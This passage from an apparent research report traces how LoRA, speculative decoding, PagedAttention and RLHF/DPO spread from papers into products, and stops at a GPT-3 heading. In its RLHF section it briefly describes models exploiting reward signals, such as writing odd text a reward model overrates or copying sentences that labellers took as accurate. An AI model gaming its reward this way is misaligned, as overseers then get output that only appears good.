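The method had barely changed since 2021, so a flaw in it can't explain most of the delay. Dettmers and colleagues found that the common practice of adding corrections only to the query and value matrices did not match full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B, and that they had to add corrections to every layer to match it. But people were already using LoRA widely before that paper came out.

Large open models, including OPT and BLOOM, were available by mid-2022, but they were less attractive to adapt than LLaMA. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than a hobbyist could afford to run, whereas Meta reported that LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Wide use of LoRA probably depended on having a model that was both strong and small. Similarly, the old algorithms in Edge's essay became famous only after suitable datasets appeared.

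ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made far more people interested in language models, which may also have contributed, although it can't easily explain the demand for image adapters. Simpler software may have sped up adoption too. The PEFT library packages LoRA with other methods of "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that a user needs only two additional commands to turn LoRA on. Hugging Face opened the code on November 25, 2022, according to the listing *PEFT*, three months after Stable Diffusion came out. But Ryu wrote separate code for Stable Diffusion, so image-model users didn't have to wait for PEFT.

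### How many adapters there are

By early 2026, users had uploaded "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs" to Hugging Face, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models of all kinds on its site in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

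Most of these adapters probably have few users. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) examined public adapters for seven popular language models in November 2026 and found that 1% of the adapters received 30% of the previous month's downloads. Many uploads are also hard to reuse. The team that made the early-2026 count collected adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the model with the most, but kept only 958 after excluding those with missing licences, unsuitable formats or technical faults.

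LoRA is by far the most widely used parameter-efficient method. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model descriptions that named exactly one such method, and 98.4% of them named LoRA. However, LoRA is not always the best choice. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on mathematics, ordinary LoRA reached 48.1% accuracy. A variant that scales the correction differently reached 53.2% with almost the same memory, and a rival method called Lily reached 54.9% with about 3 gigabytes more. On an image task, the OFT method beat LoRA while using less memory.

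Hugging Face suggests that LoRA's popularity is self-reinforcing, because it has the most tutorials and the best software support. For example, the serving program vLLM can load LoRA adapters but not other kinds. The benchmark's settings may have favoured some methods, but a small gain in accuracy would often not justify giving up that support.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The most detailed comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate for each setup, because a poor choice could make either method look worse than it is. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

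On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final error, as long as the rank was high enough. It also needed less arithmetic. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces the last N² with about 6Nr, where r is the rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, the total falls from 50.3 million to 33.8 million, about 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

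LoRA fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could hold. Learning then slowed, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. In some tests LoRA also did worse with large batches, and raising the rank didn't help. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, worked worse than applying it only to the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trained parameters.

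In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to the model getting only about one bit of information, such as right or wrong, from each attempt. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which yields at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information. Schulman and colleagues predicted that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, but did not test this.

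The company had a commercial interest in these results. Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Bluesky Thread* that it announced Tinker, a service for training LoRA adapters, in the same week. But outsiders have confirmed parts of the work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 when data was limited, with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning. It also reproduced the tenfold difference in learning rates. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze likewise identified the amount of information in the training signal as the main limit on LoRA.

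LoRA is much less suitable for work that resembles pretraining. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 examples in one set of tests and about 20 billion tokens in another. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Schulman and colleagues agree that LoRA underperforms on very large datasets, so a developer could not replace a full pretraining run with a small adapter.

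### LoRA in phones, services and frontier systems

Hundreds of thousands of public LoRA adapters are evidence that the method is widely used, but not that frontier systems use it. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, one of the strongest models of 2021, in the paper that introduced the method, but that was an experiment and doesn't show when a product first used LoRA.

In June 2024, three years after the LoRA paper, Apple described a product that used the technique. Its phones would run a language model of about 3 billion parameters, too small to be a frontier system in 2024, and load a different adapter for each task, such as summarizing or proofreading. Swapping adapters suits a phone because each one takes up only tens of megabytes, while the phone has room for only one main model.

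According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure cloud uses LoRA when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models. Customers can adapt closed models this way, but that doesn't show that OpenAI used LoRA to make the standard versions. Tinker offers a similar service for open-weight models.

Much less is public about how closed developers train their flagship models. They need LoRA less than hobbyists do, since they have enough memory for full fine-tuning, and their supervised datasets may be too large for a small adapter. They are more likely to use it for reinforcement learning, given the results at rank 1, and it would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. Outsiders can't check, because a merged adapter adds no layers or delay. If a developer publishes the weights from before and after fine-tuning, anyone can subtract one set from the other and see whether the difference has a low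 rank, but nobody outside the company has either set for a closed model.

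## Speculative decoding and faster serving

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation from a trained language model by having a smaller model draft tokens for it to check. Google researchers introduced the method in November 2022 in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022). PagedAttention, another serving technique, dates from 2023 and lets one machine answer more people at once.

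### Why the chip waits for memory

Each new token depends on the last one, so a language model needs a separate pass for every token. In each pass of a dense model, the chip reads all the weights again but uses each one for only about two arithmetic operations.

Modern chips can do hundreds of operations for each byte they read, but a transformer generating text usually needs only a few, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding*. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 26 gigabytes of weights. An A100 chip, which reads 1.5 terabytes per second, needs about 17 milliseconds to read them for one forward pass. The pass also requires about 26 billion operations, but these take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 312 trillion per second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

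The chip wastes much less when it processes a user's prompt, because it already has all the tokens and can work on them in parallel. It could also work on the next five tokens of an answer in parallel if it had a guess at them. In the example above, scoring five tokens instead of one would raise the arithmetic time to about 0.4 milliseconds, and the chip would still read the weights only once.

### Drafting and checking

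First the small model, or drafter, generates a few tokens in the ordinary way. The large model then processes the text and all the drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities at every drafted position and at the one after. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the drafter's. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability

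min(1, p(x)/q(x))

It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the drafter does. At the first rejection it throws away the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one:

p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)), summed over all tokens y

If the large model accepts every drafted token, it samples one extra token from its own probabilities for the next position. Each pass yields at least one token, even if the model rejects every draft.

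Suppose only "tea" and "coffee" can come next. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the drafter gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The drafter proposes "tea" 90% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9, so "tea" comes out 70% of the time. The drafter proposes "coffee" 10% of the time, and the software always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the software rejects "tea" and replaces it with "coffee", the only word that the large model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. This brings the total for "coffee" to 30%, so both words come out with exactly the large model's probabilities.

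The same argument works for any two models. The chance that the drafter proposes x and the software accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The total chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p(y), q(y)), which is also the denominator of p′. Multiplying this chance by p′(x) cancels the denominator, so the chance of getting x as a replacement is max(0, p(x) − q(x)), or p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the chances of getting x by acceptance and by replacement gives p(x), so a bad drafter can make the system slower but can't change how likely any answer is.

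In practice, rounding can still change individual answers. In *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at different batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Even without speculative decoding, the average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens. Lengths also varied with speculative decoding, but not consistently in one direction, which suggests rounding differences rather than a flaw in the method.

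### How much faster it is

Let a be the chance that the software accepts a drafted token, and g the number of drafts per pass. If a is the same for every token and the outcomes are independent, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, each pass of the large model produces (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2, or 3.36, tokens on average. The large model scores five positions to produce them, so it does about 49% more arithmetic per token than in ordinary decoding.

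Drafting also takes time. If one run of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time that one run of the large model takes, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by gc + 1. With c = 0.05, the 3.36 tokens per pass give a 2.8-fold speedup.

A more accurate drafter can be a worse choice. Leviathan and colleagues tested several drafters with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on English-to-German translation. When the models always chose the most probable token, a drafter with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 75% and made translation 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 82% but made translation only 1.7 times as fast, because the drafter itself was much slower. With random sampling, the small drafter made translation 2.6 times as fast.

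Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind had independently developed the same core idea. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), they applied it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that took 14.1 milliseconds per token. They trained a 4-billion-parameter drafter that took 1.8 milliseconds per token. It had only eight layers, because a deeper one would have lost time on communication between chips. With random sampling, Chinchilla became 1.92 times as fast at summarizing and 2.46 times as fast at writing code, with similar scores on both tasks.

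### From a 2018 idea to Google Search

The idea of guessing and checking tokens is four years older than the 2022 paper. In *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) added extra output layers to a transformer so it predicted several future tokens at once. The model then kept the longest run of predictions that matched what it would have chosen one token at a time. This roughly doubled its speed with no loss of quality, and looser matching made it up to four times as fast with some loss.

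Developers had to train the extra layers in this version, and the exact method worked only when the model always picked its most probable token, whereas chatbots often sample at random. *Speculative Decoding* (2022), which another group first posted that March, used a separate drafter for tasks that turn one text into another. In November 2022, Leviathan and colleagues supplied the acceptance rule for random sampling and showed that existing small models could serve as drafters. The method a chatbot company would want was not ready until then, so November 2022 is a fairer starting date than 2018.

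DeepMind's paper came out in February 2023, three months after Google's. Its experiment used Chinchilla, one of the strongest models of 2022, but Chinchilla was a research system, so the paper doesn't show when the method was first used in a product. The first firm evidence of product use is from December 2024, when Leviathan and colleagues wrote that Google used speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in several other products. They didn't say when this use began, so the lag from Google's paper to a product is at most 25 months and could be much shorter.

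In August 2025, Meta's GenAI and Infra teams called speculative decoding a standard method in *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* and described in detail how the company used it in production for its Llama models. Google had also written that it saw adoption throughout the industry. Neither company listed which rivals used the technique, but together their statements suggest that it became a default no more than about 33 months after publication.

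Meta's account also shows how much engineering it took to turn a short algorithm into a working service. Batches ranged from 1 to over 100 requests, so Meta's teams wrote software that changed the pattern of drafts to suit the load. Removing points where the GPU and CPU waited for each other cut the time per token by 8% to 12%. Doing the CPU's bookkeeping while the GPU was busy saved about 10% more.

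### Drafters built into the large model

A separate drafter takes up memory, and a suitable one may not exist. A newer approach, EAGLE, attaches a small network to the large model, and this network drafts tokens using vectors the large model has already computed. A later version, *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), combines vectors from early, middle and late layers, and made models up to 6.5 times as fast in the team's tests. EAGLE influenced how DeepSeek-V3 predicted several tokens ahead, according to Li and colleagues, and DeepSeek's design in turn influenced EAGLE-3.

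Researchers at universities and Microsoft published EAGLE-3 in March 2025. By December, nine months later, engineers had put it into production on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models. LMSYS's *From research to production* reports that it made Llama 4 Scout generate tokens two to three times as fast. To train the drafter, the engineers took only the prompts from public conversations, filtered them, and had the large model write new answers, because some of the conversations came with restrictive terms or contained personal information. This deployment was for open-weight models, so it doesn't show that Gemini uses EAGLE-3.

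Outsiders can now produce a drafter for a new model within days. Google released the open-weight model Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, and the consultancy Thoughtworks had trained an EAGLE-3 drafter for its 31-billion-parameter version by April 6. The training run took about two hours on eight chips, according to Thoughtworks' *Google Released Gemma-4 Four Days Ago. We Already Made It 1.72× Faster* (2026). The team had to fix three bugs in the serving software and a memory fault, because Gemma 4 mixes two kinds of attention layer that store different amounts of data.

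The 1.72x speedup in the title is for chat, and the speedup was only 1.05x on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Thoughtworks attributes the difference to code being unpredictable, but DeepMind got its larger speedup on code. The drafter's training data seems a more likely cause, since about 80% of it came from two collections of chat conversations and the team cut every example to 1,024 tokens.

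Google offers its own drafters for Gemma 4, which make the model up to about three times as fast, according to InfoQ's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction Delivers up to ~3x Faster Token Generation* (2026). In June 2026, Google described a drafter built into Gemini Nano, the small model on its Pixel 9 and 10 phones. Cohen and Ramanovich (2026), in *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, report that the drafter correctly predicts nearly two extra tokens per pass in everyday use. The drafter reads the main model's stored keys and values instead of keeping its own, and the design uses up to 130 megabytes less memory than a separate drafter.

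### Why the gain shrinks when a server is busy

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic units, but a busy server has fewer of them. When a server processes many requests together, it reads the weights once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with every request. In the earlier example of a 13-billion-parameter model, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at about 208 tokens per pass. Without drafting, that means 208 requests. With four drafts per request, the large model scores five positions for each, so the limit arrives at about 42 requests. Beyond it, every rejected draft costs time that the chip could have spent on another user's answer. (Real limits differ, since chips rarely reach their peak speed and must also read the attention cache.)

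The batch size depends on traffic rather than being set directly by the company. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) estimates it with Little's law, by which the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time each request takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes four seconds, about 40 are in progress. The same service can therefore gain a lot from speculative decoding at night, when fewer requests arrive, and very little at its busiest hour.

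Early papers mostly measured one request at a time. Liu and colleagues tested several versions in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent in vLLM. The table compares their results with others at larger batches. A "tree" means the drafter proposes several alternatives at each position instead of a single chain.

| Test | Speedup at small batch | Speedup at large batch |
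|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: EAGLE, school mathematics | 1.73 (1 request) | 1.21 (128 requests) |
| Liu and colleagues: EAGLE-3 with a wide tree, school mathematics | 1.85 (1 request) | below 1 (64 requests) |
| *AgentSpec*: EAGLE-3, coding agent | over 2.5 (1 request) | below 1 (more than 32 requests) |
| Li and colleagues: EAGLE-3 in SGLang | – | 1.38 (64 requests) |
| Meta's teams: own version of EAGLE | – | 1.4 to 2.0 |

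A speedup below 1 means that speculative decoding made the server slower. Wide trees slow the server sooner because the large model has to check many more tokens. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics test, the software accepted fewer than 10% of the drafted tokens when there were 21 per pass, compared with about 42% for a chain of three.

The results for chains are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE-3 still sped up Qwen3-8B at large batches, while *AgentSpec* found that it slowed the same model down, also in vLLM. The workload or the settings probably explain the difference. Meta's better figures come from its own heavily tuned software. Its teams also note that with long texts, reading the attention cache can keep memory the bottleneck even in large batches, so speculative decoding can still help.

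Speculative decoding can be less effective for mixture-of-experts models when batches are small. Checking several tokens may require experts that a single token wouldn't have used, so the chip has more weights to read. According to Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction*, the drafter for the model's 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version may bring no gain for a single user on some hardware. Larger batches reduce the problem.

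Generation speed matters more for reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.64x to 1.80x with EAGLE-3 on difficult mathematics and science questions, about the same as on ordinary text.

### Paged memory and vLLM

Batching helps only if the requests fit in memory together. The server must keep a key-value cache for every unfinished request, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OPT-13B, whose cache takes up 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a maximum-length sequence of 2,048 tokens. On a 40-gigabyte A100, the weights leave about 12 gigabytes for the cache.

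Earlier software reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, often large enough for a request of the maximum length. At 1.6 gigabytes per request, only seven requests fit in memory, even if most answers turned out to be short. Kwon and colleagues found that 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in existing systems held data for actual tokens.

PagedAttention adapts a solution from operating systems, which divide a program's memory into pages and store them wherever there is room. It splits the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and allocates them as the text grows. A table records where each block is, and the attention kernel uses it to find the blocks one by one. A request with 100 tokens occupies seven blocks, or 112 places, instead of 2,048. Each request wastes at most 15 places. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, the answers can share the prompt's blocks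 until they diverge.

When memory runs out, the server pauses some requests. It either copies their blocks to CPU memory or deletes them and recomputes the keys and values later. Recomputing is fairly fast because the server already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this method. It handled two to four times as many requests as the best existing systems with the same delay per token. On real chatbot conversations, it sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of an idealized version of the rival system Orca that knew the length of every answer beforehand. Orca's code was not public, so the team had to write its own version, which makes the comparison imperfect. vLLM also sustained up to 22 times the rate of Nvidia's FasterTransformer, but part of that gap came from scheduling. vLLM could add a new request to the batch after any token,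 while FasterTransformer had to finish the whole batch first.

Looking up blocks made the attention kernel 20% to 26% slower than Nvidia's, but this slowdown was small compared with the benefit of larger batches. The advantage over Orca mostly disappeared when the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT served short texts on machines with plenty of spare memory, because computation was already the limit there.

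Paging doesn't change the model's answers, and the team released its code, so other developers could try it at little risk. Mistral worked on vLLM for the release of Mixtral, three months after the paper, which suggests that a leading open-weight developer already expected its users to want vLLM. Meta wrote in August 2025 that its production system, which is separate from vLLM, also stores the cache in pages. Paging therefore reached a large company's own service within 23 months of the paper.

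Companies that use both paging and speculative decoding face a trade-off, because paging makes room for larger batches, which use up the idle computing capacity that speculative decoding needs. The two are also hard to combine in software. A tree of drafts contains alternative tokens for the same position, which makes it difficult to store in a cache built for one continuous text. Meta's teams solved this by using pages only for the text before the drafts and handling attention among the drafts separately.

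## Learning from human feedback

Unlike speculative decoding and paging, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to change a model's answers. A pretrained model can continue almost any text from the internet, but that doesn't mean it will follow a user's instructions. RLHF trains it further on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers published the method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, and it took about five years to reach a major product. Its simpler successor, direct preference optimization (DPO), reached a leading open-weight model in seven months.

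### How the method works

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. The model then generates several answers to one prompt, and people pick the best or rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and the difference between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

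P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so a wrong prediction changes the reward model more.

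In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and training has made answer A eight times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.5 × log 8, or 1.04, so A's reward falls from 2 to 0.96. If B's probability hasn't changed, B keeps its reward of 1 and is now slightly ahead. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to write strange text that the reward model overrates because it wasn't trained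 on anything similar.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human feedback to train programs that controlled simulated robots or played Atari games, not language models. People compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program's behavior. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a program trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Human feedback beat the true reward in the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but the program never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert.

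The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Feedback was already cheap in 2017. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

OpenAI's first published version for text came 27 months later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and asked people to pick the best of four outputs. After 5,000 such choices, the model could continue a story in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

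The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 choices, the model mainly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers apparently used it as a quick sign of accuracy. On posts from the discussion site Reddit, labellers chose the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

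In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into managing the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout the project. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The models were also larger and built like GPT-3. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains some, but not most, of their advantage.

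### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to the whole range of its customers' requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for some prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs at once yields 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than judging each pair separately.

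The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of a few people. RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

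On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its programming interface and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. But *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) says in a footnote that the deployed models used a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that this method was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had given the top mark. Customers were therefore using models trained on human feedback, but without the reinforcement learning described in the paper. An earlier version, available since January 2021, had been trained only on human-written answers.

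ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and there the record is clear. OpenAI (2022) described training it with a reward model and PPO, after trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The first-use lag depends on which paper starts the clock and on whether the January release counts:

| Starting paper | Months to InstructGPT as the default | Months to ChatGPT |
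|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 (robots and games) | 55 | 65 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 (text) | 28 | 38 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 (summaries) | 16 | 26 |

RLHF became the default method for chatbots within 76 months of the 2017 paper and within 11 months of ChatGPT's release. In October 2023, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison of chatbots that listed RLHF as the method behind GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat.

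### What filled the time

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), Paul Christiano, who led part of this work at OpenAI, explains the delay. A colleague helped build a prototype with a recurrent language model in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to have a working version for language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged such schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team had to build its own software for training large models while other people at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2. So for the first two years, the main obstacle was the lack of a language model good enough to be worth training with human feedback.

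Labelling took up much of the third year, as the difference between the two summarization projects shows. Christiano thought the second project's result looked ready for production, but OpenAI didn't change its default model for another 16 months. Part of the delay came from the difficulty of finding suitable prompts. Customers rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3 because it didn't follow them well, so Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write some. They trained an early model on these, put it online, and collected customers' requests. OpenAI could hardly have collected these requests before it had customers.

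The product also gave OpenAI a reason to use human feedback, because about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no simple automatic score. InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, so computing costs can't explain the delay in adopting the technique.

It is less clear how much developers lost by waiting. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use. If so, developers lost little by waiting. A commenter replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, was a much worse product, but the commenter was relying on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues have firmer evidence.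 Their raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated human-written answers. That comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the stronger kind of imitation that OpenAI deployed in January 2022, which also used the model's own best outputs.

### Direct preference optimization

PPO is awkward to run. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) lists four models involved in RLHF: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. The model being trained must also keep generating new answers, which is slow.

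Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed in May 2023 that developers could train on the comparisons directly. They began with a known result. For any reward function r, the model π* that maximizes the reward minus the drift penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the model:

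r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The formula for human preferences uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

The language model now also serves as the reward model. Training needs only this model, the frozen copy and a fixed set of comparisons. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model could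 degenerate and produce nonsense.

The DPO experiments were small, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The researchers had not tuned β much, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The only available PPO model did no better than a baseline that had not been trained on human feedback, so the researchers compared DPO with another method.

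### From DPO to Llama 3

Tunstall and colleagues released Zephyr, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper. They used an existing dataset of several models' answers to 64,000 prompts, rated by GPT-4, so they hired no labellers. They trained the model with a free software library, and each run took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained using RLHF with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was still weak at mathematics and code, and the team had not tried to make it safe.

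Mistral used DPO two months later for the chat version of Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues report that it scored 8.30 on the same test. Meta followed with Llama 3 in July 2024, 14 months after the DPO paper. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better.

Meta kept the reward model, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes several rounds of training. In each, a reward model picked the best of many generated answers for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then used mostly fresh comparisons of outputs from the latest models. Fresh comparisons help because fixed datasets contain answers that the improved model would no longer give. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017. When they collected all their feedback at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned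 to keep the ball in play forever without scoring.

### Whether the second technique spread faster

If Llama 3 counts as DPO's first frontier system, its first-use lag is 14 months, compared with 55 or 65 months for RLHF. DPO benefited from earlier work. Rafailov and colleagues trained on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published, and Zephyr's developers could start from a strong open model.

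But DPO is also much simpler than RLHF, and might have spread quickly even without these advantages. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Counting from September 2020, when RLHF had good base models and a working labelling process, it took 16 months to reach OpenAI's default model and 26 months to reach ChatGPT. DPO was hardly faster than the 16 months. Comparing only two techniques isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it suggests that most of RLHF's long lag came from building things that later methods could reuse.

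DPO hasn't replaced RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, published in March 2025, credits DPO with simpler and more stable training, but in September 2025 *LLMs4All* still contrasted Llama 3, which used DPO, with other model families that use RLHF. (Mixtral, which that contrast overlooks, also used DPO.) Closed developers seldom disclose which algorithm they use, and they could use both, as Meta did with reward models and DPO. Leading developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason about problems with checkable answers, so they have less to gain from avoiding it when training on human feedback.

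## How fast rivals reproduced GPT-3 and reasoning models

The replication lag is the time between one developer's model and a rival's comparable one, so it can be short even when the original idea took years to develop. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and rivals took 23 months to release an open copy. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and a rival released a comparable open-weight model about four months later.

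### GPT-3

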